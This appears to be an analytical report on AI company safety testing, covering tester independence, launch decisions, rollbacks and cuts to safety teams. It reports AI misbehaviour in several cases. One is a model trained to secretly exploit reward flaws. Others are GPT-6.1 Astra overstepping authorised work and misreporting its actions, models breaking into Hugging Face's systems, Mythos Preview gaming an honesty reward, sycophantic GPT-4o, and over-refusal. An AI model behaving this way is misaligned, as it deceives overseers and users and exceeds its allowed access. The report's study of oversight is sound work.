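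The second experiment used 112 people recruited through newspapers and campus flyers. They worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. A panel of accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million. After advising their clients, the advisers each wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the panel's figure.

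Even in private, sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers admitted to some bias but greatly underestimated it. Those working for buyers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

How advisers were paid had no significant effect on their private valuations, though the researchers had expected it to matter more. Some advisers received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. In the third experiment, with another 112 people, it also made no significant difference whether advisers chatted with their clients first, sat beside them or never met them. Sellers' advisers still gave much higher private valuations than buyers' advisers, at $16.5 million against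 $11.3 million.

If AI testers behave the same way, their bias comes from working for one side, and taking away their shares in the company would not be enough to make them impartial. That would be a reason to change who they report to, not only how they are paid. But the lack of an effect from money or friendship is weak evidence that these don't matter. Each experiment split 56 advisers into six groups, so it could have detected only a large effect. A few dollars is also a poor test of how $1 million in shares or a career would influence someone.

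The bias also works in both directions, since buyers' advisers gave estimates that were too low and sellers' advisers gave ones that were too high. An evaluator whose organisation exists to warn people about dangerous AI also has a side. A company whose testers stopped reporting to the head of product and reported instead to a committee set up to look for danger might replace one bias with another. That could still be worthwhile if missing a catastrophic fault is much worse than delaying a safe model.

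### Banks and internal auditors

Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang that offers a rare comparison of two teams inside one credit-rating agency. Both teams assessed collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that lost much of their value in the 2008 financial crisis. The internal surveillance team's assessments were more accurate than those of the team closer to the business, and the gap between the two sets of assessments predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same company, so distance from the business may help even without outsiders. The surveillance team may also have had better information or more skilled analysts.

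Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 74 large US banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. According to the paper's later journal version, banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better results during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also followed by a lower risk of extreme losses and higher returns on assets.

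Supporters of separation would expect these results, but the banks chose their own arrangements. Suppose one bank has a cautious chief executive who dislikes risky mortgages and pays the chief risk officer well, while another has one who loves growth and thinks risk officers are a nuisance. When house prices fall, the first bank does better and an outsider credits its risk officer, but the mortgages might have been just as safe without one. Measuring the score a year before the losses doesn't solve the problem, because a cautious culture lasts longer than a year. The DORA survey of software teams has a similar weakness.

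A bank may also hire more risk officers because it knows it is taking large risks, which would make strong risk management look less effective than it is.

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* that setting up a board risk committee didn't reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable, and many large banks had one before the law required it. Perhaps it helps directors choose which risks to take. The result is consistent with the finding about strong risk functions, since a committee may achieve little without a strong risk function reporting to it. But it suggests that an AI company can't expect much from creating a board committee and changing nothing else.

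The closest evidence on internal audit comes from *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013), which examined misconduct such as fraudulent accounts, bribery and misleading disclosures. Ege used proprietary data because companies don't have to disclose how good their internal auditors are. In the published article, Ege (2015) reports that companies with better internal audit were less likely to have had such misconduct, even after accounting for the quality of the board, its audit committee and the external auditor.

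Those controls account for the possibility that good boards hire good auditors. They can't fully account for the possibility that an honest chief executive, who would never have committed fraud anyway, funds the auditors generously. Misconduct is also hard to count because undiscovered fraud goes unrecorded. Good auditors may prevent some frauds and expose others, and exposing them would make their companies look worse.

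Ege's measure of quality is also a composite, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of independence. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015) treats independence and competence as jointly important, much as the 2011 bank guidance did. In a study of UK companies, Ismael and Kamel found that competence did more than independence to curb accounting choices that make profits look better. If that were also true of AI, a company with money for only one improvement should hire an expert, such as a chemist, rather than make its testers more independent. But accounting tricks are quite different from dangerous models, and this study also compares companies that chose their own auditors.

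### Access and skill in tests of AI models

The clearest AI experiment concerns access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a secret aim. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores answers, and such programs have flaws. The researchers taught their model to exploit these flaws, including invented ones such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so.

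Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Their methods included searching the training data and using tools that reveal which concepts are active inside a model. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

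Four teams are too few to measure the value of access precisely, and the fourth team might have been less skilled or less lucky. The researchers also planted the fault themselves, so the training data contained strong clues. Still, the result fits Apollo's argument for giving evaluators the training records as well as the finished model. It fits the case for embedded employees equally well, since they usually have that access. The experiment was not designed to compare employees with outsiders, so it can't show which argument is stronger.

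In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests, although OpenAI's o3 performed well. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, apparently to avoid giving wrong answers.

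A rival's tester doesn't depend on the developer for her salary and would probably enjoy finding a fault. She also brings tests that the developer's own staff didn't design. But each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. Each also knew the other's models much less well than its own and lacked an insider's access to the other's training records. The companies did not report how many of the problems the models' developer already knew about, so the exercise can't show that outsiders found more than employees had.

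### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Another way to test what outsiders add is to give them a company's finished safety argument and see what they object to. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) did this for Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

Anthropic had planned to rule out that the model could match an entry-level researcher if it scored below 0.6 on one set of research tasks. The model scored 0.613, so the remaining evidence was mainly a survey of 16 staff, which asked whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met that threshold.

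METR found that five of them had originally given a different answer. Anthropic had asked those five to clarify what they meant, and then counted everyone as a no, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that staff may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer in a conversation. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by also questioning some of the people who had originally answered no.

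The answer options were also too coarse. The most reassuring one, "Unlikely", covered any probability below 50 per cent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that none believed the model met the threshold, but few people would call a 40 per cent chance very low.

METR's main objections drew on different kinds of evidence:

| Objection | What METR used |
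|---|---|
| Five people first gave a different answer | Anthropic's published system card |
| The lowest option covered everything below 50 per cent | Survey questions that Anthropic shared |
| The survey's title and wording invited low answers | The same survey questions |
| One person never answered the main question | Correspondence with Anthropic |
| Staff may misjudge how much AI helps them | METR's earlier experiments with software developers |
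| AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it | The published argument |

Three of the six points depended on access to private material and one on METR's experience. A careful reader could have raised the other two from published documents. An auditor inside Anthropic with the same material and experience could have made all six, but might have had less reason to look for them and would have needed permission to publish them.

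Anthropic had also reviewed the section internally and gave METR a copy of that review, but METR doesn't describe in its document what the review covered. Anthropic's reviewers may have missed the problems, which would suggest that outsiders find more. Or they may have raised the problems without getting them fixed, which would suggest that outsiders are better placed to insist on fixes.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March 2026 and a draft review on 14 April. By the end of April, it expected Anthropic to make two corrections, disclosing that one person had not answered the main question and describing the improvements to the model's tools as "modest", as the survey had. METR dropped those two objections from its updated review and kept the rest.

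METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but said that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests pointed that way and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. METR therefore exposed a weak argument for a conclusion that was probably right. It was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though Anthropic allowed publication and removed nothing.

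An earlier pair of reviews comes closer to a comparison of insiders and outsiders. In 2025, METR and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team each reviewed an Anthropic report on whether the company's models might sabotage its work. Anthropic (2025) published both reviews. The team that wrote the report largely agreed with them and saw many ways to improve it, but didn't endorse every concern. So a team employed by the company but separate from the report's writers can produce useful criticism and see it published.

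For its outside review, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts, then obtained more private evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied a draft of its internal review. The insiders' help probably improved METR's work, but it also means nobody can tell what METR would have found without it.

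## Whether findings change what the company does

METR's review persuaded Anthropic to correct two statements in a report, which cost the company almost nothing. Holding back a model costs far more, perhaps $65 million a week for a company of Anthropic's size, based on the guesses used earlier. A tester can therefore honestly report a serious fault and still fail to persuade the company to hold the model back. In a handful of cases the warning, the decision and the outcome are all public, although the accounts come mostly from the companies, journalists and court records.

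### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions, picked the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on a small share of users. Users clearly preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back the next day after using it, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

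Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand and said it felt off. It flattered users and prolonged conversations. Three employees recalled that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a milder account, in which some testers sensed that the model was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal objection.

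OpenAI launched HH because users who had tried it liked it. The company hasn't named the person who made the decision, but Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. HH reached all users on Friday 25 April, and they began complaining at once. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. By Sunday night OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

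The previous version, which OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying, and this version was one of them. It was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH, the withdrawn version, was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases.

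The testers had much of what supporters of embedded testing ask for. They knew the product, they tried the model before launch, and managers considered their opinion. Reporting to the board might not have helped, because directors would have seen good scores and one team's unease. The testers lacked a rule that let their judgement outweigh the scores. The tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress, and it had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

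OpenAI changed its launch rules within a week. It promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on testers' judgement even when the user data looked good. It also added sycophancy to its launch tests and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed AI systems before release. That year Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4 but later confirmed that it had.

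Some of those users seem to have encountered the chatbot that caused a scandal in February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India had apparently come across it months earlier. According to Semafor, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, maintained that the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before launch. Any complaints from India that reached the people preparing that launch didn't prevent it.

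Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified about the test in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she thought the model posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to get used to following its safety procedures before the technology became more powerful. The test mostly harmed the rule that the joint board must approve releases. Microsoft could release the model without that approval because it had the model, the servers and the customers.

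OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what had happened. Altman didn't tell them about the test, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard of it informally after a board meeting. Altman had also told them that the joint safety board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. McCauley testified at the trial that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust him, Piedmont Exedra reported. This is the best support in any of these cases for Schuett's argument that a board needs its own source of information, because an internal auditor could have quickly checked Altman's statement against the safety board's records.

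### Meta and Google

At Meta, child-safety staff warned in early 2024 that the company's chatbot companions could have romantic or sexual conversations with minors. Their messages became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. According to Reuters, the messages suggest that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access anyway and rejected parental controls. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a false picture. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's written guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed that passage after Reuters asked about it. In January 2026, the company announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

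The same lawsuit brought some of Meta's test results into court. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified in February 2026 that one chatbot product had failed about two thirds of Meta's own red-team tests on child sexual exploitation. Meta replied that the test results were the reason it had never launched the product. If so, the red team's findings stopped a launch, and the public learned of this only because a state sued.

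Google's best-documented case is the March 2023 launch of its chatbot Bard. The New York Times reported the following month that two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, edited their report and reportedly removed the recommendation not to launch. She said that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks, and that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether to proceed with an experiment. Google released Bard to a limited group of users. If the reviewers had been able to report directly to the board, directors could at least have read the unedited report.

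### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at completing tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But the new model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the work users had authorised and the other of how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

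On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. It did so only after The Wall Street Journal broke the news that day, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

This is the clearest public case of an internal finding that stopped a release before any customer used the model. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests for deception could not normally block a launch. The rules it adopted after withdrawing the GPT-4o update may explain the change. The testers also had stronger evidence this time, because two scores had worsened, whereas before they had a feeling that something was off.

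However, cancelling GPT-6.1 probably hurt OpenAI's business less than it might appear. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation, so it already had new products to sell. Caution was also good publicity after a summer of incidents, and OpenAI signed the White House accord the next day. The same test results might have had less influence on the decision if the company had been losing customers to a competitor with a better model.

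Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. OpenAI appears to have decided alone, and managers who are free to cancel a launch are usually also free to approve the next one.

### The training pause of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, several of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. On 7 August the company also announced that, after its own evaluations, it could not rule out a "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks in Astra, then an unreleased model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

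OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold at that point. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted that run on 28 August under stricter security requirements. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, initially to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

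OpenAI gave both the incident and the evaluations as reasons for slowing down, so the case can't show whether an internal finding alone would have been enough. The company later described the two-week pause mainly as a response to the incident, while the evaluations led to tighter controls on Astra and a delayed release. Staff may also have had influence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that more than 1,100 employees of four AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development, and that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses.

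The new rules also let more people stop a training run. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams at once. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to persuade the chief executive first. But researchers who want their run to finish have a reason to call an alarm false, so the rule works best if someone later reviews the alarms they dismissed. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI says it also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

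Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. When pauses are ad hoc, a tester can't know in advance whether her next finding will lead to one.

### Rollbacks and limited releases

Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises, for several weeks, and had also paused cyberattack tests of unreleased models. Outside events led to these decisions: OpenAI's disclosure, which had prompted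 Anthropic's retrospective review, and a further incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported.

Anthropic had acted on purely internal findings earlier in the year. In February staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes in its code to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with caveats to earn a reward for honesty. They threw away three days of training and resumed from a version that had not learned these habits. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were creating environments faster than anyone could check them. It found problems in more than a tenth of the environments in use and reinstated those only after repairing them.

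Later that month, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of partners after internal tests, according to News Trends' *Alarm as Unreleased AI Breaks Free During Safety Test*. But Anthropic's own staff had already been using the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the company had allowed 24 hours for an alignment review before expanding that internal use, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. Even a company that always acts on its testers' findings gains little if it decides before they have had time to find the problem.

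In August 2025, Microsoft was preparing to sell access to Grok 4, a model built by another company, xAI. After Microsoft's red team reported "ugly" results, the company offered the model to selected customers in a private preview instead of launching it fully, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025). Microsoft could hold back a full launch without losing much, since it had many other models to sell and had not spent years building this one.

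### What made companies stop

| Case | Who could stop it | Who raised the concern | What led to the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI's managers | The team that shapes ChatGPT's tone | Complaints from users after launch |
| GPT-4 in India | A joint safety board on paper, Microsoft in practice | OpenAI, reportedly | Nothing |
| Meta's companions | The chief executive | Child-safety staff | Suspension for teenagers after press reports and lawsuits |
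| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's leaders | Safety staff | Internal tests |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI's leaders | Safety and security staff | An incident and internal tests |
| Anthropic's February rollback | Not disclosed | Staff monitoring the training run | Internal monitoring |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Anthropic's leaders | Staff and an outside institute | Incidents |
| Grok 4 at Microsoft | Microsoft's managers | Microsoft's red team | Internal tests |

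There is no sign that the testers answered to the board in any of the cases where a warning prevailed, so findings can change decisions without that kind of separation. Separation might still help, since the testers whose warnings failed didn't have it either. Meta's staff and Google's reviewers might have done better if independent directors had read their objections.

How much a company loses by stopping seems to matter more than the reporting line. Anthropic lost three days of training in February, and Microsoft only postponed a full launch of another company's product. By contrast, keeping teenagers away from a popular feature, or withholding an update that brings users back every day, slows the growth a company is trying to achieve. A company can reduce the loss in advance. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, for example, OpenAI's leaders agreed to release an earlier, already tested version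 if the evaluations found anything alarming, a company representative said in an article carried by the Sun Journal.

Findings are also more likely to change what the company does when everyone accepted a threshold before the results came in. The people who tested GPT-6.1 could point to a threshold the model had missed, while those who tested GPT-4o had to argue for a threshold and show that the model had missed it, when the company's user data already suggested otherwise.

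### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are not a fair sample, because the public mostly hears about overrides that ended badly and acts of caution that the company or a reporter chose to publicise. A company usually has no reason to announce a fault that a tester found and an engineer repaired the same week, and it has a good reason to keep quiet when a manager overrules a tester and nothing visibly goes wrong.

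This can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose two companies each have 100 serious findings in a year:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings acted on | 80 | 40 |
| Of these, made public | 4 | 6 |
| Findings overruled | 20 | 60 |
| Of these, made public | 5 | 3 |
| Overruled, as a share of public cases | 56% | 33% |
| Overruled, as a share of all cases | 20% | 60% |

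Company B overrules its testers three times as often, but a reader of the news would trust it more because it has a busier press office and better luck.

How quickly a mistake becomes public also depends on the kind of fault. Hundreds of millions of people could see that ChatGPT was flattering them, so OpenAI's mistake became public within hours. If managers had overruled a warning that the model would tell a persistent user how to make a toxic agent, the launch might have looked like a success for years. Public cases are therefore better evidence of how companies treat embarrassing faults than of how they treat rare, catastrophic ones.

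Anthropic's August post describes a case in which warnings went unheeded without an executive having to overrule anyone. Automated monitors had flagged some training environments as defective, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic mentioned this in a single sentence and didn't say how many flags reviewers had wrongly dismissed. It disclosed the February rollback only six months after it happened. Both disclosures came in a post about the company's response to incidents that were already public.

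## Whether the teams keep their money, staff and authority under pressure

A company can act on all of a team's warnings and still break up the team a year later. Testers are easy to cut when revenue falls, a rival pulls ahead or the company prepares to sell shares, because nobody sees the faults they would have found. In most of the well-documented cases since 2022, teams lost money, staff or authority. But cuts are more newsworthy than hiring, and in several cases the company and its critics describe the same change in opposite terms.

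### Layoffs at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Twitter employed a small group of researchers under Rumman Chowdhury to study whether its algorithms were fair. They published awkward results, including a 2021 finding that the timeline favoured right-leaning politicians over left-leaning ones in six of seven countries. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and a week later laid off about half of its 7,500 staff, saying it was losing more than $4 million a day. According to CNBC, Chowdhury's team lost all but one of its members, while the trust and safety department, which removes abusive posts, lost about 15 per cent. Hardly anyone would have noticed that a study of the timeline never appeared, whereas advertisers would have noticed within days if abusive posts had stayed up.

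Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. It had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft closed it in March 2023, during layoffs that affected less than 5 per cent of the company's workforce. The news site Platformer obtained a recording in which a vice-president told the team that senior executives were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

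Microsoft replied that it still had its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and that it was investing more in the field. It later reported that the number of people working on responsible AI had grown from 350 to more than 400 in the second half of 2023. Only about a third of the 350 worked on responsible AI full-time in 2023, so the total could grow even as the company lost a full-time team that worked directly with designers.

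Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022. In November 2023 it moved most of its Responsible AI team into the group that builds generative AI products, saying that this would bring the staff closer to product development. That is the argument for embedding testers, and Meta may have meant it, but a company that wanted to get rid of a central team without announcing a cut would give the same reason.

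Managers could close these teams without asking the board, a weakness the teams shared with most testers at AI companies. None of the teams was strictly a red team or an audit function.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The team lasted ten months. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never got close to 20%.

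The company reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and staff could ask for extra chips in between. According to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. One source added that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The wording allowed at least three readings:

| Reading of the promise | Share of July 2023 computing power |
|---|---|
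| A fifth every year | 20% a year |
| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5% a year |
| A fifth in total, mostly at the end | 1–2% a year for three years, then 14–17% |

According to Tech Brew's summary, the New Yorker's later investigation put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. Under the last reading, OpenAI could still have argued that it was on schedule, because it could provide almost all of the computing power in the fourth year. A promise with those terms doesn't protect a team in its first year.

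Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, was also one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. He left the board after Altman returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage then got worse, because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for more chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team had access to the board only through Sutskever and lost it when he left the board.

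Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then broke up their team of about 25 and folded its work into wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the computing power, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said publicly that they wanted less theory about future systems and much more testing of models under development, which could have helped red teams but not Leike's researchers.

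OpenAI added oversight at the top of the company after the team below was broken up. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that the company created its Safety and Security Committee weeks later, with Altman as one of its leaders. Altman left the committee that September, and it became an independent committee of the board.

Staff kept leaving, however. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 remained by August. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI's risks. This is one critic's count of the staff, but no official figure contradicts it. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team. He complained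 of increasingly tight limits on what he could publish, Fortune (2024) reported.

### From months to days

A company can weaken a test team by giving it the model later, even if it doesn't cut salaries. OpenAI spent six months checking and revising GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that in May 2024 staff had to fit the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, and that managers had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners, although a company representative conceded that this wasn't the best approach.

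In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it was confident in its checks for catastrophic risks. METR, an outside organization that tested o3, said it had done so in a relatively short time.

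The comparison with GPT-4 overstates the decline, because those six months included repairs as well as tests. Automation also saves time, but it saves the most on failures that testers already know how to look for. Testers presumably did not know to look for the abilities that took two months to find.

Testing time may have recovered a little since then. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, though Anthropic had allowed only 24 hours for its own alignment review of Mythos Preview. Developers don't regularly publish how many days each test team gets, so there is no way to tell whether the decline of 2024 and 2025 has continued.

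### Automated risk review at Meta

For years human reviewers at Meta had to approve changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that might affect privacy or safety. In May 2025 NPR obtained internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of conditions to meet before launch. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people.

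Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex questions, and that it audited the automated decisions. But a former executive said that launching more products with less scrutiny would create more risk. The disagreement is partly about which products count as low-risk. If the product team's own answers to a questionnaire decide that, the people who want to launch have a large influence over whether anyone checks their work.

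In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation because, its chief privacy officer told staff, automated processes needed fewer people. A US Federal Trade Commission order required Meta to review privacy risks but didn't prevent the cuts, since it didn't set the number of human reviewers. European law may have done more to prevent cuts. An internal announcement seen by NPR said that decisions about products and user data in the EU would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

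### A new standard at Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic changed the standard that its testers and reviewers check against. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the implied promise to pause if the company couldn't keep risks acceptable. The change did not require anyone to leave, and GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

Anthropic gave two reasons for changing its policy. The first was that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful competitors and lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, which would have triggered very expensive protections or a pause. The second reason amounts to an admission that the commercial cost of a finding can influence whether a company makes it. Anthropic responded by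 reducing that cost. It could instead have given the decision to somebody who didn't bear the cost, such as the board.

The test for AI research also changed. Under the old policy, the next threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk. The new policy replaced that threshold with a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and dropped the promise of an affirmative case. Anthropic made the change the same month Claude Opus 4.6 narrowly exceeded the cutoff score meant to rule out the old threshold.

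Anthropic had good reasons to think the old threshold was badly defined, and the timing doesn't show that it changed the threshold because its model was about to cross it. METR later agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. But after the change, a reviewer could no longer use the old promise to demand an affirmative case. The new policy also added sabotage by AI models to the risks it covered and removed radiological and nuclear risks without explanation.

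Critics disagree about how much the original promise was worth. It had always contained an escape clause, in a footnote, for cases where competitors behaved recklessly. GovAI's reviewers already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and came to view the change more favourably because the new Risk Reports and roadmap reveal more about the company's reasoning. They still wanted firmer commitments, such as minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's safety goals.

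OpenAI had made a similar move in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It also dropped persuasion from the list of abilities it tracks.

### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes and to plan how to contain them. The team's leadership changed often. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024. Around the end of 2025 the company advertised for a new head at a salary of $550,000, Fortune reported. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and he held the post for about five months.

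Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026 during a reorganisation that put one executive in charge of both research and safety, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of that month, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI described the change as streamlining. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests".

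On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI says its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. OpenAI and the newspaper mostly agree about who does the work, but disagree about whether the arrangement still counts as a team. Both describe separate leaders for separate risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job, though Scandinaro now studies self-improving AI.

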